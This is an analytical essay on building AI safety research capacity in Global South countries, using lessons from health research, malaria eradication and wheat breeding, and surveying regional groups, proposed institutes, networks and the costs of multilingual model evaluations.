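The Commission recommended that every country do what it called Essential National Health Research (ENHR) and spend at least 2% of its health budget on this research. It particularly wanted more work on epidemiology, policy, social science and management. It also wanted scientists from rich and poor countries to work together on problems such as tuberculosis, pneumonia and mental illness. This division roughly follows how useful the findings are in other countries. A better treatment for pneumonia will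 probably work in most countries, but a study of why Malawian clinics run out of antibiotics may be of little use in Peru.

The Commission expected the two kinds of research to support each other. Its successor, the Council on Health Research for Development (COHRED), explains that national agendas were meant to be the starting point for global research. A country that had never studied its own problems would have trouble telling an international programme what to work on.

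### Did countries follow the advice?

COHRED and the task force that preceded it worked on ENHR with about forty countries. In 1996 an outside team evaluated the effort, and COHRED accepted the team's report. The evaluators wanted more work on setting priorities, coordinating donors and keeping coalitions together. They also called for specific ways to link national and global research. The Commission had recommended both six years earlier, and people were still working out how to connect them.

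*Ideometrics*, a 2025 review of methods for ranking ideas, says that governments welcomed ENHR but made only modest use of it. It cites a search of medical papers from 2001 to 2014, which found that only 0.6% of the papers that tried to set health research priorities used ENHR. This figure probably understates ENHR's influence, since a health ministry can set priorities without publishing a paper.

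Ghana offers a more detailed test of locally led research. *Towards fair and effective North–South collaboration* (Kok, Gyapong and colleagues, 2017) describes a programme there that the Dutch government funded from 2001. Ghanaians set a national research agenda, and each year Ghanaian professionals proposed studies that matched it. Ghanaians led the studies and could invite Dutch researchers to join.

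Dutch science councils had resisted this plan. They wanted to identify the research priorities in the Netherlands before choosing a partner country. They also insisted on starting somewhere they were not very active, to protect their existing projects. When Ghanaians did set the priorities, these were very different from those of foreign funders and researchers.

The number of proposals rose from 13 in 2001 to 94 in 2005. Kok and colleagues take this as a sign that Ghana had more research capacity than anyone had noticed. Researchers may have seemed scarce partly because there was little money for the questions they wanted to ask. The programme paid for 79 studies in all. An evaluation of the first 30, based on 113 interviews, found that people had acted on the results of most of them. The evaluation had no comparison group of foreign-led studies, so it can't show how much of this success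 came from local leadership.

Ghanaians controlled the programme's agenda but not its funding, and it closed in 2008 after Dutch development policy changed and its political support in the Netherlands collapsed.

### One plan for malaria

The campaign to eradicate malaria is a famous example of a standard plan that left little room for local research. Governments launched it at the World Health Assembly in 1955, with technical advice from the World Health Organization (WHO). It relied on spraying the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. One treatment kept killing them for six months or a year. If enough mosquitoes died, the parasite could no longer pass from person to person. Teams could then stop spraying and look for the last cases.

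In *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011) recount how planners assumed they already had all the knowledge they needed and considered further research unnecessary. The planners also tried to prevent local departures from the central plan. International money went only to countries that adopted the plan's goal and methods. Campaigns stopped draining the marshes where mosquitoes bred and replaced experienced malaria scientists with new staff who would follow instructions.

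Managers applied even rough guidance rigidly. When they asked how rare malaria had to be before they could stop spraying, WHO's experts suggested fewer than 0.5 cases a year per 1,000 people, and later 0.1. The experts also told them to consider local experience and the capacity of local services, but the managers treated the numbers as pass marks.

The clearest failure was in Sri Lanka, which had been a model for training malaria specialists. Malaria returned there as an epidemic in 1968 and 1969. The surveillance system had not responded to four years of worsening figures, and its managers had not used thirty years of local knowledge about when epidemics tended to occur. In southern Mexico, mosquitoes avoided the insecticide, and planners were slow to recognise such "problem areas". In both places, someone who studied local conditions and had the authority to change the plan could have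 helped.

Ireri and colleagues use the campaign to illustrate their framework for AI risks. The hazard was the same everywhere, but African countries had weak health systems and far more places where people could catch the disease. They argue that the campaign failed in Africa partly because it applied one strategy with little adaptation.

Africa is a weaker example than Sri Lanka, however. *Analysing malaria events from 1840 to 2020* notes that the 1955 resolution excluded Africa. WHO later supported trial projects and preparatory programmes there, but according to Nájera and colleagues, nobody knew from the start how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. The problem was therefore more the lack of a method than Africans copying a foreign one. Africans needed better shared tools as well as better local knowledge.

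The standard plan also worked in some places. Jamaica started its programme in 1958, and WHO declared the island free of malaria in 1965. *A 'Textbook Pattern'?* (Jones, 2013) finds many of the usual faults of a top-down campaign in Jamaica's programme, which succeeded anyway. Most of the worldwide campaign's gains came in countries that already had good malaria control. Its setbacks also had causes besides rigidity. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, parasites became resistant to the drug chloroquine, and in 1963 the United States stopped contributing to a WHO malaria fund, having supplied more than 85% of its money.

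The campaign reduced support for local and shared research alike, because few funders want to study a disease they expect to disappear soon. Work on new drugs revived only when resistant malaria spread in Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War and the US Army began a large research programme.

The later smallpox campaign avoided some of these mistakes. Its planners gave countries principles and sample methods instead of orders, and treated continuing research in the field and the laboratory as essential. The campaign succeeded, though Nájera and colleagues caution that smallpox spreads and responds to treatment very differently from malaria. China, a closer comparison, eliminated malaria from most of its territory with its own system for finding and treating cases, and used WHO's methods only selectively.

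### When should a small country breed its own wheat?

The best data on when to import new technology and when to develop it locally come from wheat breeding. Many poorer countries get wheat varieties from the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT), a research centre in Mexico. *Efficiency of research investments in the presence of international spillovers* (Maredia and Byerlee, 2000) compares two kinds of national programme. A testing programme plants imported varieties in local fields and releases the best ones to farmers. A breeding programme does the same and also crosses plants to create new varieties.

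A typical testing programme had two scientists and needed 5 years to release its first variety. A typical breeding programme had five scientists and needed 12 years to release a variety of its own. Each scientist cost about $20,000 a year. Maredia and Byerlee discounted future benefits by 12% a year, so a dollar was worth 57 cents if it arrived in 5 years and only 26 cents if it arrived in 12. In their model, breeding beats testing if the extra wheat is worth more than the extra cost:

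Σ [ P × Q × (K_breeding − K_testing) ÷ 1.12^t ] > Σ [ (C_breeding − C_testing) ÷ 1.12^t ]

P is the price of wheat, and Q is the size of the harvest that the programme serves. K is the proportion by which new varieties have raised that harvest by year t, and C is the programme's cost in that year. Five scientists cost the same whether the harvest is large or small, so breeding pays for itself only if Q is large enough.

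Whether a country should breed its own wheat depends partly on how much more its varieties yield than imported ones. Maredia and Byerlee compared the two using CIMMYT trials of varieties from different origins in seven types of environment, such as irrigated land and acid soils. Home-bred varieties yielded about 6% more than varieties other countries had bred for the most similar environments. But they had little or no advantage over CIMMYT's varieties, some of which yielded 11% more than the local wheat on irrigated land. Maredia and Byerlee took 2% as a realistic maximum for what local breeding could add to yields.

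If a country could import only from other national programmes, a testing programme was worthwhile for harvests above 20,000 tonnes, and breeding became the better choice at 100,000 tonnes. If it could also import from CIMMYT, breeding was worthwhile only for harvests of at least 275,000 tonnes. The extra wheat is nearly the same at both breeding thresholds, since 6% of 100,000 tonnes is 6,000 tonnes and 2% of 275,000 tonnes is 5,500 tonnes.

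Maredia and Byerlee then applied the model to 69 programmes in 35 developing countries.

| Result for the programme | Programmes, without CIMMYT's wheat | Programmes, with CIMMYT's wheat | Scientists per million tonnes of wheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs more than it returns | 9 | 9 | 90.5 |
| Makes a profit, but would make more by only testing | 9 | 19 | 8.1 |
| Breeding is the best choice | 51 | 41 | 1.9 |

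With CIMMYT's wheat available, 28 of the 69 programmes were spending too much. The 19 in the middle row would have looked successful in an ordinary evaluation because they earned a good return on their money, but they could have earned more by letting someone else do the breeding. Maredia and Byerlee blame the overspending on the prestige of plant breeding, national pride, rewards for scientists who create new varieties, a lack of economic analysis, and imitation of the international centres.

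This is the best evidence for Wiaterek and Perlo's warning against replication, and it leads to a similar recommendation. Maredia and Byerlee suggest that countries import technologies that work in many places, such as wheat varieties, and use their own scientists for problems that depend on the site, such as how to manage soil and water. Countries that import varieties still need skilled researchers at home to work out which ones to plant. National programmes together spent more on testing and releasing CIMMYT's wheat than CIMMYT did.

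The study has important limits. CIMMYT helped pay for it, and it concludes that many countries should rely more on CIMMYT. Maredia and Byerlee also assumed that imported wheat would remain free and available, although the international centres' budgets were already being cut. They warn that wheat is unusually easy to share, because growing conditions and tastes vary less than for other crops. When they assumed that buyers would pay 10% more for a locally bred variety, the harvest needed to justify breeding fell by more than 30%.

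Safety filters may be as easy to share as wheat varieties. Bansal and Mishra trained one filter on Hindi and another on Assamese, and the Hindi filter did almost as well in Assamese as the Assamese one.

### Who breeds for whose pests?

Importing technology works only if someone makes technology worth importing. In *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry studied whether farm technology suits the countries that invent it better than it suits others. For example, a maize variety that resists an American beetle is of little use to a Kenyan farmer whose maize is eaten by a different insect. They combined data on new plant varieties, patents and farm output with data on where each crop's pests and diseases occur.

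Research on farm technology found that inventors concentrate on conditions in the leading countries. Where pests and diseases differ more from those in the leading countries, less technology arrives and farms produce less. This is stronger evidence than a list of local problems would be, because it links the mismatch to how much farms produce.

Moscona and Sastry's findings and those of the wheat study can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Maredia and Byerlee took the available wheat varieties as given and asked whether a country should add its own, while Moscona and Sastry asked which technologies inventors create. Both can be right partly because CIMMYT breeds wheat for developing countries and tests it in many of them, so its varieties don't have the usual bias towards rich countries' farms. Rich countries have gained from this work too. Brennan (2007), in *Beyond semi-dwarf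 wheat yield increases*, found that varieties derived from CIMMYT's wheat had raised yields in Australia.

The large AI companies are probably more like Moscona and Sastry's inventors than like CIMMYT, because they have strong reasons to serve the highest-paying users first. If so, importing their safety tests would be riskier than importing CIMMYT's wheat. But the farming evidence would also support a shared centre that wrote tests for conditions common to many poorer countries, such as clinics with unreliable power. Each country could then check and adapt those tests instead of writing its own from scratch. The African task force that Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo proposed could do some of this work.

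### A nuclear plant and a mobile wallet

In their Brookings article, Wiaterek and colleagues take their examples from other technologies, including the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They say it shows the massive failures that can happen when a country ignores local risks, such as a shortage of engineers or environmental hazards.

Politics and timing explain at least as much. President Ferdinand Marcos had the plant built by the American company Westinghouse, in a deal that later drew allegations of bribery. It was essentially finished when he fell from power in February 1986. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded two months later, and the new government of Corazon Aquino decided not to start the plant. Opponents also pointed to local risks from earthquakes and a nearby volcano. A proper survey in the 1970s might have led to a safer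 site, but Aquino's government would still have had good political reasons not to open a fallen dictator's reactor in 1986. And because the plant never ran, we can't tell from its history whether Filipino engineers could have run it safely.

The other example is M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by mobile phone. Wiaterek and colleagues say its institutional backing and robust security reassured users. Security probably mattered, because few people would leave their wages in an account that thieves could easily empty. But M-PESA also belonged to Safaricom, Kenya's dominant phone company, and had a large network of shopkeepers who took deposits and paid out cash. Many people in the cities also needed a cheap way to send money to relatives in the countryside. Researchers can't tell from a single success which of these mattered most, and would need to compare services with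 similar reach but different levels of security.

M-PESA's early history is a better argument for local testing. Its designers first intended it for repaying small loans, but customers in the trial used it to send money to one another, so the company changed the product.

### How AI differs from wheat

Seed spreads slowly, because someone has to multiply it and farmers have to decide to plant it. When Maredia and Byerlee assumed that a variety took 11 years instead of 5 to reach its peak, the harvest needed to justify testing doubled, and so did the harvest needed to justify breeding. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and a clinic in Malawi can download a new safety filter the day it comes out, so importing is even more attractive for software than for wheat.

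But cheap copying also makes research easier to export. The wheat model counts only the benefit to the harvest a programme serves, which is why small countries rarely pass the threshold. A team in a small country that writes a good safety test can give it to every developer in the world for almost nothing. The work could be worth its cost even if few people at home used it, provided its funder cared about benefits abroad.

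A wheat programme can spend 12 years on a variety, but AI companies replace their models within months. A five-year test of one chatbot would probably end after people had stopped using it. A small team should therefore put most of its effort into things that outlast a particular model, such as the nurses' questions in the Kano example, a reliable list of market traders, or staff who know how to run the test again.

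They will need to run it often because a company can change an online chatbot overnight without telling the clinics that use it. The seed in a farmer's store, by contrast, is still the variety that the scientists tested.

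## Who is doing this work, and what has it produced?

People in poorer countries who want to work on AI safety usually take one of three approaches. Some join institutions in rich countries, or work on those institutions' questions from their home countries. Some build their own versions of what rich countries have, such as a national language model or a safety institute. Others adapt foreign methods to suit their own country. Brazilians have an old name for this last approach, *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. In the 1920s, the writer Oswald de Andrade and other modernists wanted Brazilians to swallow European art and turn it into something of their own.

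Programmes don't always do what they set out to do, so sorting them by what they have published is more informative. University groups and small non-profits have produced most of the research so far, and the best of it adapts foreign methods. Official institutes and networks outside Singapore have mostly produced plans.

### Latin America

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded, is probably the largest AI safety group in Latin America. It has a couple of hundred members and is centred on the University of Buenos Aires. BAISH teaches introductory courses, holds weekly workshops in which members rebuild the experiments in recent papers, and offers a six-month scholarship with a stipend and a mentor.

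Its members publish on much the same subjects as laboratories in London and San Francisco. Some have studied whether people can detect harmful plans by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Others work on debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a person who knows less than either can judge which is right. Members have also built tools to make tests for chemical and biological dangers more reliable, and looked for weaknesses in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence.

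Almost none of this work is specific to Argentina, so Wiaterek and Perlo would probably discourage it. Much of it began at hackathons, where teams have only a few days to produce a result, and few projects that short will change how large companies train their models. The work seems more useful for training researchers, since a student can go from a first course to a first paper.

BAISH's graduates have few places to go. Latin American universities have strong machine learning groups, but none has a permanent programme in technical alignment, with professors, computers and jobs. People who want a career in the field tend to leave, and an idea from one weekend rarely leads to years of research. Some Latin Americans in the field think leaving is the right choice, because the best opportunities to influence AI are in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union.

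Two of the region's best-known routes into the field have already closed: Condor Camp, which Brazilians founded, and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The region's oldest programme dates only from 2022, so few people have had time to become senior enough to train others.

MiJaBench, the hate-speech benchmark in English and Portuguese, had a more stable base at the Federal University of Goiás. It adapts adversarial testing, a standard method in foreign laboratories, to Brazilian minorities and Brazilian insults. Its team could also draw on other Brazilian work. Okolo suggested testing models on Brazil's national high school exam, and Brazilian researchers have built benchmarks from that exam, the bar exam and the exam for doctors who trained abroad. These tests measure ability, but safety testers need them too. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in Portuguese,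 its exam score helps show whether it lacks the medical knowledge or has it and fails to use it.

Spanish has no benchmark on the scale of MiJaBench, and nobody seems to have built a test of harmful requests in any of the region's Indigenous languages. Researchers have, however, run joint translation projects in languages such as Quechua, Guaraní and Nahuatl since 2021. Those projects would give a safety team some text and, more importantly, people who know the languages.

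LatamGPT is Latin America's clearest attempt to build its own AI model. The Chilean AI centre CENIA coordinates the project, which trained an open model on regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages. The project's supporters want Latin Americans to own a model that represents them. CENIA does not seem to have published systematic tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests or has dangerous capabilities.

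Owning a model solves the problem of access, but training it on local data doesn't make it safe. For example, the Qwen model that researchers adapted to African languages became less safe in English. The Goiás group could easily run MiJaBench on LatamGPT to see how it compares.

### Africa

African groups have published more about what should happen than about how particular models behave. Researchers from the ILINA Program, for example, helped write Ireri and colleagues' framework for severe risks, which will be much more useful once someone builds and runs the tests it calls for. The University of Cape Town hosts an African hub for AI safety, and Jonathan Shock, a researcher at the university, helped write *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, the fullest plan for the continent so far.

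That plan has 25 authors, including Wiaterek and Abungu. It cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries, which found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8%).

The 26.8% shows how rarely AI safety came up in African policy before 2024, but it is almost no guide to how much research Africans were doing. The survey's researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, so they missed nearly everything that followed that month's Bletchley summit, including South Africa's draft AI policy of 2024. They counted a country as active if they found even one of three things: a relevant government policy, a government action, or some work by a group outside government. Kenya was the only African country with all three, and part of the evidence was a digital masterplan which said that a future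 strategy should make AI safe.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* makes five proposals:

- African governments should base their AI rules on human rights, with particular attention to the people most likely to suffer economic harm.
- The continent should have its own AI Safety Institute, to test locally developed models, study regional risks and speak for Africa abroad.
- Schools, universities and online courses should teach people how AI works and how to recognise its dangers.
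- An early warning system should detect deepfakes and disinformation campaigns, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
- The African Union should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The forum may be more valuable than it sounds, because one of its jobs would be to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. Together, governments that buy software have far more bargaining power than a single research team offering a company its tests.

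The early warning system is riskier. It would scan social media, messages and radio for stories that might cause violence, including in languages that companies barely monitor, such as Oromo, and alert journalists, peacebuilders and officials. But incitement is rare, so even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 incites violence, and the system catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Abdullahi and colleagues found that filters also tend to be less accurate in African languages, so the real ratio could be worse.

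A government could also use such a system against its critics. The same paper points out that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and describes activists' fears about police cameras with facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe. A tool that can search Oromo messages for incitement can also search them for complaints about the president, so the risk would depend largely on who ran it and what they were allowed to read.

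Researchers have already delivered part of the language proposal without waiting for an institute. The safety benchmarks AFRIGUARD and UbuntuGuard each cover ten African languages. But if the 25 languages are the ones that already have the most data, speakers of the other two thousand will gain little. According to the paper itself, companies could create a new hierarchy of languages by choosing the most profitable ones.

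### Asia

Singapore has had more influence on the international agenda than most larger countries. It produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in February 2026 that a second edition was on the way because the field had moved so quickly. She also wanted better testing tools, and compared AI with the Airbus A380, whose wake turbulence Singapore had to study before deciding how far away other planes should fly.

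Singapore's safety institute has since published advice on how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. The institute recommends building realistic test environments, measuring both the result and how the system reached it, and combining human graders with automatic ones. This partly answers Orembo's complaint that safety tests ignore deployment. But Singapore is a rich city-state with a well-funded institute, and Laos or Malawi would find it hard to follow its example.

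Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the same meeting that the network had to outlast the governments that created it, and that countries needed both the means to enforce their standards and experts who could anticipate the next technology. He was particularly worried about scams and deepfakes. These aims are sensible, but he described what the network should become and gave no results from it.

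India also has a safety institute. Abhishek Singh, who leads the government's IndiaAI Mission, said in New Delhi that India had 22 official languages and no adequate benchmarks for how well models worked in them. The government has put much of its effort into an international network that might produce such benchmarks.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

That network started at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) transcribes the launch. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation; the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an Indian university; the International Innovation Corps; ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute; and the Global Center on AI Governance, whose staff led work on the African agenda paper. India's safety institute was to join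 the steering committee.

Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the first year.

| Project | Partners named at the launch | What it could make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for multilingual AI | Collective Intelligence Project, Karya | Comparing models in languages that companies rarely test |
| Categories of gender-related harm | GxD Hub, Global Center on AI Governance | Counting incidents in the same way in different countries |
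| Guidelines for government purchasing | None | Refusing to buy systems that fail a relevant test |
| Better evaluation methods, applied to jobs | ITS Rio | Measuring AI's effects on workers in poorer countries |
| Tests of health information systems | None | Finding out whether AI tools help doctors and nurses |

Rachel Sibande, of the Gates Foundation, gave an example of why the health project needs local speakers. When a pregnant woman in Malawi says in her own language that her waters have broken, the literal English translation is that she has thrown away water. A chatbot that relies on the translation may miss an emergency. A Malawian midwife would think to test that phrase, but someone translating an English list of medical questions might not.

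The purchasing project could give companies a reason to fix such mistakes. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, complained at the launch that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. A health ministry could impose one by refusing to buy a chatbot until its supplier had passed the midwife's test. Small countries would have more influence if several required the same test, because a supplier would find it harder to ignore ten ministries than one.

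Even a good test covers only the language it is written in. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that her organisation was collecting data in 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Swahili, one of the best supported, differs greatly between Nairobi and Mombasa. Many young people in Nairobi speak Sheng, a mixture of Swahili, English and other languages, so a model could do well on a benchmark in standard Swahili and still misunderstand them. Chair also warned that a farming tool with a male voice could cause trouble for women in places where domestic violence is common, a risk that testing the model's answers would not reveal.

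Natasha Crampton of Microsoft thought the main difficulty was scale. Her company had worked with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests that Indian communities helped to design, and she wanted something similar for thousands of languages. She said evaluators also have to keep repeating such tests. A network of local groups could do this, but if it wants to judge companies independently, it will have to be careful about how closely it works with them.

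The network has not yet produced much. In May 2026 it announced a Global South AI Safety Report, which Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate will co-chair. The first edition should appear before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Announcing the Global South AI Safety Report* (2026). It will describe how people in Global Majority countries build and use AI, what harms result, and where existing safety frameworks fall short. The network has also asked the United Nations to support independent evaluation in poorer countries. None of its five projects seems to have published results yet. The network is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether its members do better research together than they did separately.

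### Which institutions are worth copying?

Rich countries' institutes have their own network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the members in July 2026 as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

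Several people at the New Delhi launch called Kenya the only member from the Global South. That is right if the term excludes Singapore and South Korea, which are now rich. India has an institute but is not a member, and no Latin American country is a member either. Kenya had no dedicated institute when the African agenda paper came out, and its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, had represented it. Orembo welcomes Kenya's membership and its communications regulator's scheme for supervising new AI products, but says the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems itself.

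Countries outside the network, such as Nigeria, can still use much of its work. Its first guide to good practice, completed in 2026, covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper records. France's institute has published advice for evaluators with little time or money. It suggests working out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running a quick test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

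An institute such as Britain's tests powerful models, some before release. It also develops methods, advises its government and represents the country abroad. A poorer country may need only some of these services, and could share others with its neighbours. Each of the main proposals from 2025 and 2026 would provide a different part of these services.

| Institution | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
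| African AI Safety Institute | Proposed | Pool the continent's experts and test AI under African conditions |
| AI Safety and Opportunities Institute, Brazil | Proposed | Advise a country that uses frontier models but does not build them |
| BRICS evaluation mechanism | Proposed | Assess AI independently for a group of large countries |
| Standards centre, Eswatini | Launched, with its laboratory still at the proposal stage | Train officials and auditors, and eventually certify AI systems |

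Testing unreleased frontier models is the hardest part of a national institute's work to copy. Orembo points out that institutes get access through voluntary agreements with companies. A company that has agreed to let Britain test a model has little reason to do the same for 54 African governments. This testing is probably also the least useful part for each country to repeat, since one competent test should be enough to show that a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

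But other countries have to be able to trust that test. At a summit in New Delhi in September 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa suggested one way to build that trust, proposing that BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, create an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he also called for mandatory reporting of serious incidents by companies, stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI. He talked about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, which suggests that at least one African government does not want to leave problems as clearly shared as any in the field to others.

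The mechanism would have trouble being independent. China belongs to BRICS and is home to companies that build advanced models. Ramaphosa also supported President Xi Jinping's proposal for a BRICS "AI ecosystem" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Ramaphosa warns against 'reckless' AI approach*). The existing network has a similar weakness. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says that its AI centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. American companies would be unlikely to give unreleased models to a body that included China and Russia. The mechanism could start with models that anyone can download, which would need nobody's permission, and publish its methods so that outsiders could check the results.

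A regional body is better suited to testing AI where people use it. Orembo doubts that all 54 African countries could run sophisticated evaluation institutes, because they differ so much in staff, infrastructure and regulation. She prefers one institute working through the African Union, which could pool scarce experts and build on the Union's existing data policy and AI strategy. This institute could be the shared centre that the evidence from farming supports, with a few people in each country to translate its tests, add local cases and run them.

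Wiaterek and Abungu backed a similar institute in the African agenda paper, three months after proposing their regional task force with Okolo. The two ideas are compatible, since a task force could begin the testing and become an institute if the results proved useful. Starting small would also limit the loss if governments lost interest. The African agenda paper says that even the Union's existing AI strategy will succeed only if member states are willing and able to turn it into law.

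A body that answers to governments may also avoid testing those governments' own systems, including the kinds of digital identity and welfare schemes that worry Orembo. She wants civil society groups to be part of the institute because they are often the first to hear about harms from such schemes. They would be more useful if they could also publish findings that a member state disliked.

Brazil has a stronger case for a national institute because it has more than 200 million people, one dominant language and several universities that already build benchmarks. At the Paris summit, Brazil said it would create an institute focused on environmental uses of AI. CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank, and ITS Rio have since proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute, which would give technical advice but not regulate. The proposed institute would suit a country that mostly buys its AI, but it has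 no legal mandate or budget.

Latin American governments have found it easier to draft AI laws than to set up safety institutes. AI laws and bills in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru all draw on the European Union's AI Act, with its risk levels and prohibited uses. As of mid-2026, none of them set up a working safety institute or dealt with loss of control. A law that requires companies to assess their risks is of limited use if nobody in the government can tell a good assessment from a bad one. A few advisers in each country could help with that long before anyone built a laboratory.

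Eswatini, with just over a million people, has a more modest project. Its standards authority and a company called AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The centre will first modernise the authority's own work, partly with a new AI platform, and then train officials and auditors. It hopes to add a laboratory that tests AI systems for African languages and conditions. It will not offer certification until it has reliable test methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

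Training auditors is a sensible start for a small country, but the standards they will learn have limits. ISO/IEC 42001, one of the two that the centre plans to use, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A hospital could meet these requirements and still use a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose. The laboratory would be the part that could catch the mistake, and a country of Eswatini's size might do better to share one with South Africa than to build its own.

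### Too many networks

At the New Delhi launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that networks were multiplying too quickly. Besides the one he was helping to start, he had heard of one in Africa, one in China and one at the United Nations. He wondered how many a funder such as the Gates Foundation would pay for, and wanted the networks to coordinate their work rather than compete for small shares of it.

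Twenty-nine countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The Global Center on AI Governance's *Our Projects* describes a network for policymakers from seven African and Asian countries. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI for the Global Majority teams present their research* (2026) describes a programme that Microsoft and a United Nations agency run with a Swiss university to support teams from Ghana, India, Argentina and Canada.

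This could become a burden for a country like Ethiopia, which helped to found the Shanghai organisation and also belongs to BRICS and the African Union. If all the current proposals go ahead, the same few Ethiopian specialists may have to attend meetings of three bodies that evaluate AI or discuss its safety, as well as the United Nations dialogue. That would leave them less time for testing in Amharic. Wiaterek and Perlo warned researchers against replicating existing efforts, but the institutions meant to support those researchers may be duplicating one another's work more than the researchers are.

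Ravindran also suggested that a network could justify its existence by choosing problems that researchers can't solve without working across borders, rather than ones each country would have worked on anyway. The scam operations in Myanmar and Cambodia are a better subject for a network than translating a list of harmful requests, which each country can do on its own. Researchers in Thailand could interview people who have left the scam compounds about how the gangs use AI, while teams in India and Kenya collected the messages that reached victims there. Together they could test which models would write those messages, and in which languages.

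## What does the research cost, and who pays?

Asking models questions is now one of the cheapest parts of AI safety research. A team can test five chatbots in a new language for less than $100 in fees to AI companies, but paying people to write the questions, check the answers and run the project costs thousands of dollars. The technology becomes expensive when researchers test agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, or train and inspect large models themselves.

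### What AI companies charge

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Ireri and colleagues put the price of leading models in early 2026 at no less than $10 per million tokens of output. They warned that a project needing 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month, and called this a "safety tax" on African institutions.

But 50 million tokens at that price cost $500. Their footnote cites Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models and prices, and gives no calculation. A project that used 50 million tokens every month would spend $6,000 in a year, so they may have mistaken a yearly figure for a monthly one. The error could discourage a university group that can easily afford the real price.

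Zhang and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of safeguards across languages, with 3,150 prompts, 61 model configurations and 10 repeats, or about 1.92 million responses. If each response had 300 tokens and cost $10 per million, the bill would be:

1,921,500 × 300 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $5,800

They probably paid less, because most of the models they used were cheaper. They also had another model judge every response. If the judge read 800 tokens per response at $2 per million tokens, that would add about $3,000.

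A team that wanted to add one language could send the same 315 requests to five models, ten times each. Generating the 15,750 responses would cost about $47, and judging them would cost about $25.

Some tests cost more than this. Text in many African languages breaks into more tokens than the same text in English. Reasoning models also write long notes before they answer, which customers pay for. At 3,000 tokens per response, the $47 would become about $470. Azime and colleagues tried five wordings of each classification question on the free models but, to save money, only one on the paid models. Their results for the paid models therefore depend more on how they phrased the question.

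Agents are much more expensive to test, because they read files, run commands and try again when something fails, and the customer pays for every step. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites costs of several hundred dollars to more than $2,200 to run one model once through a software engineering benchmark. At $1,000 a run, testing five models ten times each would cost $50,000. The control evaluations that Ireri and colleagues recommend often use agents too, but a short task, such as sharing out a district's malaria drugs, should cost far less than a long programming test.

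### What people cost

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could trick models into giving harmful answers in seven African languages. The researchers paid $0.50 for each translated request, $0.40 for each request that mixed English with an African language, and $0.20 for each judgement of a model's response. If they paid once for each request and three people judged each of 1,500 responses, these payments came to about $4,000. That total excludes the researchers' time and any payment to the people in Nigeria who wrote the original requests.

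Teams can't save much by leaving all the judging to a model. Akinode and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with people less often in languages with less data and in less commonly supported scripts. A Hausa or Amharic test therefore needs more human checking than an English one.

Translators for *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a study of eight African languages, earned 2.37 cents a word, or about $1,750 for the 73,742 words in each language. That came to at least $8.75 an hour. The 50 students who labelled and translated data for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asia, earned $18 an hour, a rate its creators considered higher than usual.

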